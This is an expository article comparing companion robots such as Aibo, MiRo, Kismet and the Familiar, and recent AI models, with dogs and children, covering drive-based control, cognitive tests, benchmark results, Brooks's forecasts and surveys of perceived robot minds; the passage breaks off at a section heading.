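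This design reproduces a dog's changing priorities, so the same toy can interest the robot at one moment and not at the next. It leaves out much of what a dog knows about its surroundings. The catalogue included scent tracking, but the robot in the pen relied only on colour. Its "master" was a green circle, so it could approach its master without recognising a particular person, although today's Aibo can match faces. Arkin acknowledged that Aibo was not a dog. In *An Ethological and Emotional Basis for Human-Robot Interaction*, Fujita, Hasegawa and Takagi (2002) extended the same approach to a humanoid robot, which suggests that it depended little on a dog-like body.

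### How two numbers can look like loneliness

Arkin's group built an even simpler system for a six-legged robot modelled on a praying mantis. The values for hunger and sex drive both started at zero and rose steadily, hunger twice as fast. When the robot reached an object in the colour that stood for prey, hunger returned to zero. Fear stayed at zero until a "predator" came into view, then jumped to a high value.

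An example with invented numbers shows how far such a system can go. Suppose a robot puppy has a drive for company and a drive for rest. Every ten minutes, the drive for company rises by 3 and the drive for rest by 2, and the robot acts on whichever is higher. If the action succeeds, that drive drops to zero. Resting always succeeds, but seeking company succeeds only if somebody plays with the robot. The owner goes out when both drives are at zero and comes back an hour later.

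| Minute | Company | Rest | What the robot does | What a visitor might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | Goes to the door and whines, but nobody comes | "It wants someone." |
| 30 | 9 | 6 | Is still whining at the door | "It's lonely." |
| 60 | 18 | 12 | Plays with its owner, and company drops to 0 | "It missed her." |
| 70 | 3 | 14 | Lies down and shuts its eyes, and rest drops to 0 | "All that waiting wore it out." |
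| 80 | 6 | 2 | Gets up and looks for its owner | "It wants to play again." |

The visitor's remarks are sensible and would help predict what the robot does. But the only thing in the program that corresponds to loneliness is a number that has not gone down. The program doesn't represent the owner either, so a stranger who played with the robot would have satisfied the drive just as well.

Changing the rates changes the robot's apparent character. If the company drive rose by 1 and the rest drive by 7, the robot would sleep through the whole hour, because its company drive would reach only 6 by minute 60. The same visitor might then call it a contented, independent animal.

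At the original rates, a robot whose owner never came back would whine at the door forever, because its drive for company would always exceed its need for rest. Designers of real robots have to include some way to make the robot stop.

### MiRo's layers

MiRo is a small companion robot with long ears, a tail and wheels. Its designers at the University of Sheffield modelled it on a generalised mammal rather than a dog in particular, and they copied the organisation of the mammalian brain more than any list of behaviours. *MIRO* (Mitchinson and Prescott, 2016) describes three control layers, named after the spinal cord, the brainstem and the forebrain. Each layer can adjust the ones below it, and the lower layers keep working if a higher one fails. Similarly, an animal with damage to the upper parts of its brain may still have its reflexes.

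The spinal layer handles reflexes. If a sensor under the front edge detects no floor, the wheel on that side stops turning forwards. If someone touches or tilts MiRo, it freezes and goes quiet, then slowly starts to move and make sounds again. People could easily take this for shyness. This layer's processor can respond within about ten milliseconds, far faster than a computer elsewhere in the house could over a wireless link.

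The brainstem layer stores MiRo's mood as two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. Stroking raises pleasantness and a blow to the head lowers it. A loud bang raises arousal and lowers pleasantness. A clock makes MiRo more active by day, and a separate cycle puts it to "sleep", with its head down and eyes closed, for about five minutes in every twenty. MiRo's mood changes how it holds its ears and tail, how fast it moves and how it sounds, from morose to manic.

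The same layer decides where MiRo turns. It keeps a map of the space around the robot's head and marks places where something moves or makes a loud noise. The most strongly marked place becomes the target. MiRo's mood and the kind of thing it has detected then determine whether it turns towards the target, turns away, approaches or flees. These plans compete for control of the motors. A model of the basal ganglia, brain structures that seem to help animals choose between actions, lets only one plan through. MiRo ignores apparent motion while it is moving, because turning its head would otherwise make the whole room seem to move.

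MiRo startles, turns to look and settles down again, much as a dog or other mammal does when someone claps nearby. However, its brainstem layer responds to movement and noise without working out who caused them. The forebrain layer, still under development in 2016, was meant to add learning about places. Mitchinson and Prescott hoped it would let MiRo learn the way to its own bed, which most dogs can do within a few days.

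### Kismet's drives and emotions

Breazeal designed Kismet's motivation to work like an infant's, with a person in the role of the parent. The version Breazeal described in 1998 had drives for company, stimulation, security and rest. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes a later version that kept all of them except security. Unlike the puppy in the illustration, Kismet can have too much company or stimulation as well as too little. With too little contact, the robot becomes what Breazeal labels "lonely" and tries to get face to face with someone. If a person comes too close or moves too much, the company drive rises above its comfortable range and the robot tries to avoid contact.

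Each drive also affects the robot's emotions. A drive within its range pushes the robot towards happiness or interest, and one outside its range pushes it towards sadness, anger or disgust. The same game can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the state of the drives. If somebody plays with the robot when its need for rest is already high, the play keeps it awake, and the need keeps rising until it contributes to the anger process. Breazeal expected the person to think that the robot was "cranky" because it was tired, and in an extreme case that it was throwing a tantrum.

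Kismet can also get out of the deadlock that traps the robot puppy. If a drive reaches an extreme and nobody responds, the early version of Kismet goes to sleep, which brings all its drives back into range. Breazeal compares this with babies in extreme distress, who may fall into a disturbed sleep.

In the 2003 system, when someone thrusts a toy at Kismet's face, the robot's cameras pick up the toy's colour, size, movement and distance, and a rule classifies a toy that is too close and too fast as a threat. The system then gives the event three scores, each from −1250 to 1250. A threatening toy gets 1200 for arousal, −1000 for pleasantness and −1000 for approach, the last meaning that the robot should back away. The emotion processes compete, fear wins, and the robot makes a fearful face and may try to escape. Breazeal's team wrote every such rule by hand. Other rules take the robot's drives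 into account, so even a gently moving toy is classed as undesirable while Kismet is seeking a person.

Kismet's facial expressions also help regulate its drives, because people respond to them. When nobody has shown Kismet a toy for a long time, it looks sorrowful, and a person will probably pick one up. The drive then returns to its range and Kismet stops looking sorrowful. A person who backs off when Kismet looks annoyed helps in the same way. In the first experiments, people moved sliders on a screen to supply the robot's input, because its cameras did not yet do so. *A Social Infant-like Robot* reports experiments in which people faced the robot directly or played with it using a toy.

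Kismet reproduced the way babies use their faces and cries to get care, but not how they learn to do so. Breazeal thinks babies learn to use different cries because adults respond to the early ones as if they already meant something, which is much how Proudfoot says babies learn to smile. Kismet's designers gave its expressions their meanings from the start. Breazeal intended the robot to learn from such exchanges eventually, and saw its drives and emotions as a way to keep the exchanges at a pace it could learn from.

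### A robot that stays close to its "mother"

Arkin's group took up another part of infancy, a child's attachment to its caregiver. Small children explore a strange place but stay near a parent, and they stay nearer when they are uneasy. Maxim Likhachev and Arkin turned this into a formula for how strongly a robot is drawn back to its attachment object:

A = N × α × D × φ(C)

N is the maximum strength of the pull towards a "normal" mother. The factor α is the quality of the mother's care. It is 1 for a normal mother, above 1 for an over-caring one, and 0 for one who gives no care, in which case the robot shows no attachment. D is zero in a safe zone close to the mother and grows with distance up to a maximum. The last factor, φ(C), increases as the robot's comfort C falls.

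If the robot is very uncomfortable and some way from its mother, every factor is high and it hurries back. When it is beside her, D is zero and it can wander off again. In trials with a real robot that had a tree as its attachment object, the average distance it kept from the tree increased with its comfort level, as the formula predicts.

The formula describes how children balance exploration and safety, but not how they become attached to anyone. The experimenters set α in advance, although Arkin thinks it should depend on how well the "mother" meets the robot's needs. The robot's discomfort is a value on a scale from −1 to 1, so it need not involve any distress. Arkin says the aim was to get useful behaviour from robots, not to model a human child.

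### Robots that learn by acting

Developmental roboticists try to supply what Kismet lacked by having the robot acquire its abilities through its own movements. An early example was Cog, a humanoid torso at MIT, which Breazeal names as one of the few humanoid projects of its time to explore social behaviour. Cog learned which arm movement would point to each place it could see. It looked at something, reached towards it, saw where its hand had ended up and used the error to correct the next attempt. Babies also improve their reaching by trial and error, and the method lets the robot adjust if a motor wears or a camera shifts.

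iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child that European laboratories built for this kind of research, has learned about objects in much the same way. It pushes or taps something, watches whether it rolls or slides, and uses the results to predict what a similar object will do. A one-year-old who keeps knocking a cup off a table may be finding out the same sort of thing.

In these experiments the researchers usually decide what the robot will practise, whereas babies choose much of what they practise. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's laboratory in Paris, tried to give a robot something like this choice. They put an Aibo on a baby's play mat and programmed it to prefer activities in which its predictions were improving fastest. It tended to leave things it could already predict or could make no progress with. An onlooker could reasonably call it curious, but its curiosity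 covered only a few movements and toys. A child also learns from being shown and told things, and can use what it learned in the bath when playing in the garden.

### Trying out actions in a simulation

A robot that learns in these ways has to make mistakes before it can avoid them. Winfield's group in Bristol built a "consequence engine" that lets a robot make them in simulation first. The engine underlies the self-model that Winfield hoped might give a robot feelings. Its simulator models the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. The engine copies the current situation into the simulator, runs each possible next action a short way into the future, and scores the outcomes. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses an action, but the scores can rule out dangerous ones. A moment later, the engine repeats the process with new sensor data.

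For example, suppose a robot dog is about to follow a ball across a landing while a toddler runs towards it. In the simulation, the robot hits the toddler if it goes straight ahead and falls down the stairs if it swerves left. Waiting takes two seconds and hurts nobody, so the robot waits. It can make this choice even if it has never fallen down stairs or run into a child, and it doesn't need a specific rule about toddlers on landings.

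Winfield and his colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which stood in for a person heading towards a hole. The robot with the engine left its own route to block that robot's path. When two robots stood in for people in danger, it sometimes hesitated until both had gone into the hole.

Other robots use simulation to practise. *Microduck is a robot built to fall down—and learn new tricks* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a lampshade-sized robot whose simulated twin acquires new skills by reinforcement learning. The consequence engine instead simulates the robot's present situation to decide what to do now.

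The engine reproduces a kind of foresight, which lets a child hold back from a step that looks too high. It can predict only what its designers built the simulator to model, and they also decide which outcomes count as bad. To predict that someone will walk into a hole, the engine needs a model of how that person moves, but not of what the person believes, such as that the floor is solid. A child who passes a false-belief test has to reason about what another person believes.

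### The Familiar and its learned personality

Engineers wrote most of the rules that link a situation to a response in Aibo, MiRo and Kismet. Some newer companion robots learn many of these links from examples. Colin Angle, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, showed a prototype of one, the Familiar, in New York in May 2026. It is furry and bear-like, about the size of a small dog, and doesn't speak. "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint," he told Crowe (2026), in *Inside Colin Angle’s bid to build companion robots*. Shibata had the same worry about robot cats when he chose a seal for Paro.

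The Familiar's software has two main parts. A compact AI model interprets people's expressions, gestures and tone of voice from images and sound. A "behavior engine" then chooses a response that takes account of the robot's personality, its memory and the situation. The engine was trained on thousands of narrative vignettes. Angle said that all of this runs on the robot itself, without constantly streaming data elsewhere.

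A robot that has learned from thousands of little stories may respond sensibly to situations that no engineer thought of, which a robot with Kismet's rules can't be expected to do. But its behaviour is harder to explain. A reader can trace Kismet's shrinking from a toy to the −1000 in Breazeal's paper, whereas there may be no single line in a Familiar's program that explains why it nuzzles an owner who has had a bad day.

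The public has seen a working prototype. Engadget's *One of iRobot's co-founders is now making weird little robot companions* listed a touch-sensitive coat, cameras and microphones, and Crowe reported 23 separate directions of movement. The company outlined the software in much less detail than Breazeal or Mitchinson and Prescott gave for their robots. Battery life and other specifications were not available at the launch.

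The makers' other claims about the Familiar are still promises. Angle wants it to be "hyper-loyal" and more intelligent than an animal, and the company says its personality will develop as it lives with its owner. His co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that the robot will notice when someone has been "settled and disengaged" for a long time and invite them to get up. Banino writes that it learns how to care "to all intents and purposes", but adds that the project is admirable if the robot can do everything its makers claim.

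Some of these promises would be easy to keep. A camera and a timer are enough to detect that someone has sat still for an hour, and a simple rule could then send the robot over to nudge them. To show that a Familiar's personality develops, the company would need to put identical robots in different homes and find, months later, that they behaved differently in ways that reflected the people they lived with. The company expects to start selling the Familiar in 2027.

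If the Familiar works as its makers describe, it will pick up on moods and routines, which is one of the things people value most in dogs. There is less in the published descriptions about what the robot would need for itself. Crowe points out that real pets demand attention and start interactions of their own. A Familiar may approach its owner often, but in every example its makers give, it does so for the owner's benefit, whereas a dog also approaches when it wants something for itself, such as food.

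### Toys that talk

Other makers have instead concentrated on speech. *Omnibot Reborn* (Cruz, 2026) describes how a hobbyist in Miami gave vision and a voice to a toy robot butler that the Japanese company Tomy sold in 1984. Tomy promised more than the original electronics could do. A hobbyist can now add the missing abilities at home, partly because a toy no longer needs a script for every sentence.

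In a toy that uses a language model, a microphone picks up the child's words and software turns them into text. The model, which has learned from a vast amount of writing how text tends to continue, produces a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The maker gives the toy a personality by adding instructions that the child never hears, such as that it is a cheerful bear who loves honey. Different instructions could change that personality immediately, without any of the upbringing that gives a child its character. If the toy seems to remember yesterday's conversation, the system has usually saved notes and added them to the text the model receives.

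Language models let companion robots answer questions, the most obvious ability missing from designs like Kismet, which babbles, and MiRo, which makes calls. The models produce speech as fluent as a school-age child's or an adult's, but they don't learn it the way children do. A toddler learns the word "ball" while chasing balls, and can show what it means before saying it clearly. A toy bear that talks using a language model can discuss balls at length even if it cannot find one in the room.

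Sony's engineers tried to connect words with a robot's own experience. Arkin describes how Fujita had a robot learn an object's name together with the object's effect on the robot's internal variables. When the robot later heard the name, it could identify a suitable action and the change it would cause. Arkin thought the robot then knew the word's meaning "in a sense". Its vocabulary was tiny compared with a language model's, but it also learned what each named object could do for it, which is probably much of what a dog knows about the word "dinner".

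## Tests of robots against the abilities of dogs and children

Researchers have given robots and AI models tests that psychologists designed for animals or children. When a four-year-old passes such a test, psychologists infer that the child has related abilities, because children who pass usually do. The same inference is much weaker for a robot, because engineers can build one that passes the test and does little else.

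### Leonardo and the swapped snacks

Children pass the standard false-belief test only at about age four. But infants already respond selectively in versions that ask no questions and only record their spontaneous behavior, as Fenici (2012) notes in *Embodied Social Cognition and Embedded Theory of Mind*. After Kismet, Breazeal worked on Leonardo, a robot that could understand simple commands but not speak. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) gave Leonardo false-belief tasks that needed no words.

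In the hardest of these tests, two people are present when one of them puts chips in the left-hand box and cookies in the right-hand box. One person then leaves, and the other swaps the food. The person who left returns wanting chips and tries to open the left-hand box, which now holds cookies. Later, the person who swapped the food comes back for cookies and tries the same box. Leonardo has to give each person what they want, using a control panel that opens two small boxes of its own, one holding chips and the other cookies. The box each person tries isn't enough to show what they want, because both try the same one.

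Leonardo gave the first person chips and the second person cookies. Its software estimates what each person could see from their position and infers what they would believe. The first person had not seen the swap and still believed the chips were on the left, so trying the left-hand box was a sign that they wanted chips. Leonardo opened the correct box in every task. When the researchers took its panel away, it pointed to the food's actual location, or to the key of a padlocked box, whenever the person needed help.

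Twenty adults from MIT did the same tasks. Each had a packet of chips and a packet of cookies beside them and was told not to talk. In each task, 13 to 16 of them handed over the right packet. A few others helped by pointing, and in one task four people handed over the wrong packet. Breazeal and her colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot. Some participants said they had trouble remembering where everything was and who believed what.

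This doesn't mean that Leonardo understood people better than the adults did. It reliably remembered a handful of objects, and ten cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on people's headbands and gloves to the millimetre. Its designers had also specified its task, which was to help someone get a snack, whereas the adults had to work out what sort of help would be useful. A four-year-old doesn't need markers and can use the same understanding for other purposes, such as hiding a biscuit or telling a lie.

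The researchers tried to make the ability more general. They used the same software for lessons in which a teacher puts pegs into blocks but misses a blue block because a barrier hides it from her. A pupil who ignores the barrier might learn to fill every hole except the blue block's, while one who considers the teacher's view would learn to fill them all. Of 20 adults who watched a live teacher, 6 clearly learned to fill every hole, compared with 1 of 21 who saw only pictures of the result. The lesson differs from the snack task, but both depend on working out what somebody could see, whereas children's theory of mind also covers things like why a friend is sulking.

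### Robots in front of mirrors

In the usual mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks a child's or an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find the mark on itself. Most two-year-olds pass, but dogs generally don't, perhaps because they rely so much on smell. A robot that passed would be more like a toddler than a dog in this one respect, but it might still be far less capable than either.

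In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) got a humanoid robot to recognise itself in a mirror without any social understanding, by having it learn how its motor activity related to the movement it saw. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* describes how Nico, a robot that Scassellati designed, does this with what he called a "dumb simple algorithm". Nico moves its arm in front of a mirror, and if an arm in the mirror moves at the same time, it identifies the reflection as itself.

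When BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* covered Nico in 2012, the robot could identify the reflection of its arm but had not yet taken the full mirror test. Justin Hart, the doctoral student who led the work, wanted Nico to use a mirror as drivers do, to work out where the things around it really are.

Matching a reflection's movements to one's own is a sensible way to find oneself in a mirror, and toddlers may do something similar when they wave at their reflection. But this wouldn't work with a photograph, because nothing in it moves, and many children can recognize and name themselves in photographs soon after they pass the mirror test.

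Another robot, Cogito, passed the mark test in simulation by logical deduction. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues) lists the statements its designers gave it. These were that an agent that makes the same movements as Cogito twice is its reflection, that a red splotch on its reflection means a splotch on itself, that wiping its forehead removes the splotch, and that it doesn't want one. Cogito reasoned from these statements and wiped its forehead. The test is interesting in children because they pass it without being told any of this.

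### The Nao that heard itself speak

Bringsjord's group also attempted a harder puzzle, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed as a test of self-consciousness. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills do nothing, and two make a robot unable to speak. An experimenter asks the robots which pill they were given and accepts an answer only with a proof.

The group staged this in 2015 with three Nao robots. A tap on the head stood for swallowing a pill, and the researchers had muted two of the robots. When the experimenter asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill, failed for lack of information and tried to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot made a sound. It heard itself, recorded that it had spoken, and tried the proof again. It already had a rule that a robot can't speak after taking a dumbing pill, so this time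 the proof worked and the robot said, "Sorry, I know now!"

Several news stories said that the robots had shown a degree of self-consciousness. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015) called this "a gross exaggeration". The robots needed only well-known patterns of logical reasoning and rudimentary self-observation, since they had to remember what they had just said. Self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but a system can observe itself without being self-conscious.

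Bringsjord does not think his robots are self-conscious either. He believes no mere machine could be, and describes the project as engineering robots to pass well-defined tests. His paper openly states how much the designers supplied. In the group's computer simulation of the puzzle, the program gave the robot the statement that it had said "I don't know", so the robot did not have to recognise its own voice. The experimenter then had to type the question again. A child who has lost her voice to a cold makes a similar discovery when she calls out one morning and hears herself, but she has to realise on her own that this matters.

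### Tests that no one can prepare for one by one

The designers of Leonardo, Cogito and the Naos all knew in advance what their robots would be tested on. Researchers can make such preparation harder by setting hundreds of varied tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapted experiments from research on animal cognition for a competition between AI programs, the Animal-AI Olympics. A typical experiment hides food behind a screen and records whether the animal goes round to look for it. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a later version with 900 tasks. They used it to test programs that learn by reinforcement, including Dreamer-v3, then one of the best.

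Animal experiments are useful for testing robots because psychologists have spent a century trying to rule out simple explanations of clever behaviour. An animal that finds hidden food may have remembered where it was, or may just have walked to the last place where something moved. A second task, in which something else moves after the food disappears, can distinguish between these explanations. A program that has only learned to go where something last moved will do well on the first task and badly on the second.

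*Exploring Exploration*, a 2020 proposal, went further by putting children in the same 3D video game as a learning program, with a controller that limits them to the program's four actions. This makes the comparison fairer, because both face the same problem with the same means. It also takes away much of what a child would use in a real room, such as hands, balance and an adult to ask. A program that did as well as the children would still need a working body to do the same outside the game.

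### AI models against schoolchildren

The most recent comparisons with children involve vision-language models, AI models that process both images and text. These models are not robots, but a robot can use one to interpret images from its cameras. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of vision-language models with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tasks were all multiple choice and covered arithmetic, vocabulary, sentences, patterns, mental rotation and theory of mind, which was tested with stories about what people believe and feel.

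The models did well on language and arithmetic but poorly on patterns. In mental rotation, which involves picking which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third rather than its mirror image, every model did about as well as random guessing.

The models also did badly on different questions from the children. Children did relatively better than the models at addition and relatively worse at fractions. The hardest arithmetic questions for the models were the ones that required counting objects in a picture, which many children can do before they start school. A model that can do fractions but miscounts objects in a picture doesn't match a child of any age, even if its total score equals the average for eight-year-olds.

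On theory-of-mind questions, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. This may not mean that a small model has the social understanding of a five-year-old, because small models' scores can be unstable. When the researchers varied the instructions, one small model's score on these questions ranged from 40.5 to 59.5 percent. The questions are also available online, so some models may have been trained on them.

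The newest models that Tan and colleagues tested were GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, and developers have since released stronger ones. The test conditions may also have hurt the models' performance, because the researchers shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of answers, including any reasoning.

Results in this field can go out of date within months, as those from another vision test did. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 visual puzzles that need little language, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. It scored 49.7 percent overall, the best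 result of any model in January 2026, while adults averaged 94.1 percent. On puzzles about counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, it scored 20.5 percent and adults scored 100 percent.

Eighty children from one school, aged three, six, ten and twelve, tried 20 of the puzzles. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only about four answers. Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into descriptions and lose the details, whereas people compare the shapes directly.

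Six months later, the AI developer Kimi (2026) published scores on the same benchmark for its new model and several competitors' models. These models could write and run Python code during the test, for example to enlarge part of a picture.

| Who took the test | When | Could run code | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | No | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | No | 34.4 |
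| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | No | 49.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Yes | 81.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Yes | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Yes | 90.5 |
| Adults | January 2026 | No | 94.1 |

The gap between the best model and adults fell from 44 points to less than 4. Some of the improvement may be due to the code, which the earlier models didn't have and children don't use. This matters more for whether a model sees as a child does than for whether a robot could find the right bin. Either way, the January result no longer shows what AI models can't do.

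The same caution applies to physical reasoning. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget poured water from a wide glass into a narrow one and asked children whether the amount had changed. Until around six or seven, children tend to say the narrow glass has more water, because the level is higher. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title in March, before the July models in the table came out.

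### Brooks's forecasts

Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics for five decades and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked himself on them every year since. He predicted that a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would arrive no earlier than 2048. He also predicted that a robot that has "any real idea about its own existence", or understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does, would not arrive in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050, when he will be 95.

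In August 2026, Brooks settled several of his other forecasts early but left both of these standing (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks, 2026). He has not published a calculation that leads to 2048. When he made the dog forecast, he wrote only that the task is much harder than most people imagine, and that many think we are already there but "we are not at all there". Readers have to infer his reasons from his more general writing about robots.

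One is memory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) complained that language models have no memory they can update beyond the text they are currently processing. He thinks they will need some form of episodic memory (memory of particular events) and probably a way to keep changing as they run. He doesn't expect an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030. Such a system would know what is the same as yesterday and what has changed, as a dog does when it notices that the sofa has moved or that one member of the family hasn't come home.

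Another reason is that ordinary houses are hard for robots to get around. Brooks says that children of three or four can walk into a house they have never seen, step around clutter, climb the stairs and find their way around. By four, they can open doors with unfamiliar handles and close them safely. He knows of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that can get around a cluttered house and manage even one step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigate rooms impressively but cannot handle steps. He dismisses videos of dancing and somersaulting humanoids as "humanoid robot theater" because the robots have practised for exactly those floors and walls. In August he added that the homes in such videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

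This draws on a distinction Brooks has made since 1991 between situated and embodied robots. A robot is situated if it responds to what is going on around it, and embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. In his view, a talking robot head that reacts to a person's words and expressions is situated but barely embodied. He thinks current training methods ignore the forces and inertia of real bodies, or try to cancel them out, and so treat robots like characters in a video game.

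Brooks's experience deserves some weight, since iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. He says most of his errors since 2018 came from expecting too much too soon. But he grades his own predictions, and he recently added a category for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but, in his view, aren't what people had promised. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis in that category because people can still give the cars instructions remotely. If a popular robot dog appeared in 2030, he might classify it the same way.

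### The case for earlier dates

Brooks's dog forecast is easier to prove wrong because he wrote that the robot must *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. The robot would have to convince the people who live with it, but it would not need a dog's feelings, or even most of a dog's abilities. McLaughlin and Rose, and later Danaher, already thought that robots might soon meet behavioural standards of this sort.

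The most direct challenge to Brooks's prediction comes from Colin Angle, who founded iRobot with Brooks and Helen Greiner. Angle hopes his bear-like Familiar, due on sale in 2027, will be loyal and intelligent, which comes close to promising two of Brooks's three qualities about twenty years before Brooks expects them. This is only a maker's promise, but Angle knows as well as Brooks does how robots fare in real homes.

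Brooks's argument about houses also applies less well to dogs than to children. Dogs can't open most doors, and nobody expects them to carry parcels. Small four-legged robots can already scramble over obstacles, but Brooks doesn't count them as home robots, because they move their legs so fast that they would be unsafe around children and they can do nothing else useful. The safety problem is serious, but the lack of usefulness is hardly an objection to a robot dog, since people don't keep most pet dogs to do chores. Owners might also accept having to carry a robot dog upstairs, as some people do with elderly dogs.

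Developers have found partial substitutes for memory. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, roughly the length of several novels. Talking toys already use saved notes, and with that much room for them, a companion robot could greet a child by asking about a swimming lesson from months ago. The model itself doesn't change, as Brooks complains, but an owner may not be able to tell.

The models are also improving quickly. Besides the leap on *BabyVision*, scores on an index of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A forecast for 2048 has to allow for more than twenty further years of such work. If AI models also help to design better motors and training methods, robots' bodies could improve as well.

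These results still fall some way short of what a dog does in a living room. The July models earned their scores on still pictures, at their highest reasoning settings and with no time limit. A dog has to judge in a fraction of a second whether a toddler is about to fall on it. The largest models are also far too big to run inside a toy, so a robot that relied on one would have to send its camera images to a distant computer and wait for the reply. Even a robot with better scores could still injure someone who tripped over it.

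Even so, 2048 looks late for a robot that only has to seem like a dog. The forecast mostly requires attentiveness and apparent loyalty, which depend largely on software, where progress has been fastest. Brooks's date would be easier to defend if he had predicted a robot that matches a dog at everything a dog does, including running through a wood after a scent.

The forecast about the six-year-old will be harder to settle, because it requires a robot to have a "real idea" of what people are. A language model can already answer many questions about what characters in a story believe, but Brooks evidently doesn't think this is enough. A robot might persuade more people if it noticed, unprompted, that a girl was looking for her shoes in the wrong room because her brother had moved them, and then decided whether to tell her or join in the joke.

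## Survey ratings of robot minds against animals, infants and objects

Brooks's forecast about dogs depends on how a robot seems to the people around it, which surveys can measure. Since 2007, psychologists have asked large numbers of people how much of a mind a robot has compared with a chimpanzee, a baby, an ant or a rock. Respondents usually see a photograph and perhaps a sentence or two about each one, then rate what it can do or feel.

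### How many ratings become two numbers

A survey that covers 18 mental capacities and 13 beings produces 234 average scores, which is too many to compare by eye. Researchers simplify them by looking for capacities whose scores rise and fall together. A small example with invented ratings from 0 to 10 shows the idea:

| Being | Pain | Hunger | Planning | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
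| Baby | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 9 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Robot | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Beings that score high for pain also score high for hunger. The correlation between the two scores is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Planning and self-control have a correlation of 0.97. But the correlation between pain and planning is only 0.33, and the other pairings of pain or hunger with planning or self-control have even lower correlations.

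Averaging pain with hunger, and planning with self-control, therefore loses very little information. The dog gets 9.5 on the first average and 3.5 on the second, the baby 9.5 and 0.5, and the robot 0.5 and 6.5. These two scores place each being on a map with two axes. A researcher has to name each axis based on the capacities that belong to it, and here "experience" and "agency" would be natural choices.

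Most of the surveys use a more general method called principal component analysis. It finds the dimension that accounts for the most variation in the ratings, then a second that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The researchers decide how many dimensions to keep, then usually rotate the axes so that each capacity lies close to just one of them. A capacity's loading on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in the capacity's ratings that the dimension accounts for.

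### Kismet, the chimpanzee and the dead woman

The field's two dimensions come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which surveyed people about thirteen characters. These included a frog, a pet spaniel called Charlie, a two-year-old chimpanzee, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman who had recently died, God, and the robot Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling afraid. Respondents compared the characters in pairs, marking on a five-point scale which was more capable of it. Online volunteers completed 2,399 surveys.

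Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, so experience explains about 94 percent of the variation in hunger and agency about 2 percent. Self-control showed almost the reverse pattern. Other capacities were less clearly tied to one dimension. Thought, for example, had loadings of 0.68 and 0.73, so it belongs about equally to both.

Respondents rated Kismet's agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, but rated its experience close to the dead woman's. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) reported that respondents attributed neither dimension to the dead woman. As with Kismet, they saw God as having agency without much capacity for feeling. Respondents had read that Kismet responds to people with facial expressions and "vocal babbles". Breazeal had designed these to make people treat the robot like an infant, but reading about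 them did not make respondents think Kismet felt much.

The analysis forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, so a character's agency score is roughly what remains after accounting for its experience. The published loadings imply that hunger lowers the agency score, with a weight of about −0.24, and self-control raises it, with a weight of about 0.31. Kismet therefore gained agency points for never getting hungry and the chimpanzee lost some for getting hungry, so their scores don't show that people think a robot plans and controls itself better than a chimpanzee does. The scores are also relative, because respondents only compared one character with another.

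Gray and colleagues also compared groups of respondents. Republicans attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did, but also less to the girl, the woman and the chimpanzee. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual threshold. They also asked whether respondents owned a dog, but they describe no difference between dog owners and other respondents.

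### The dispute over the number of dimensions

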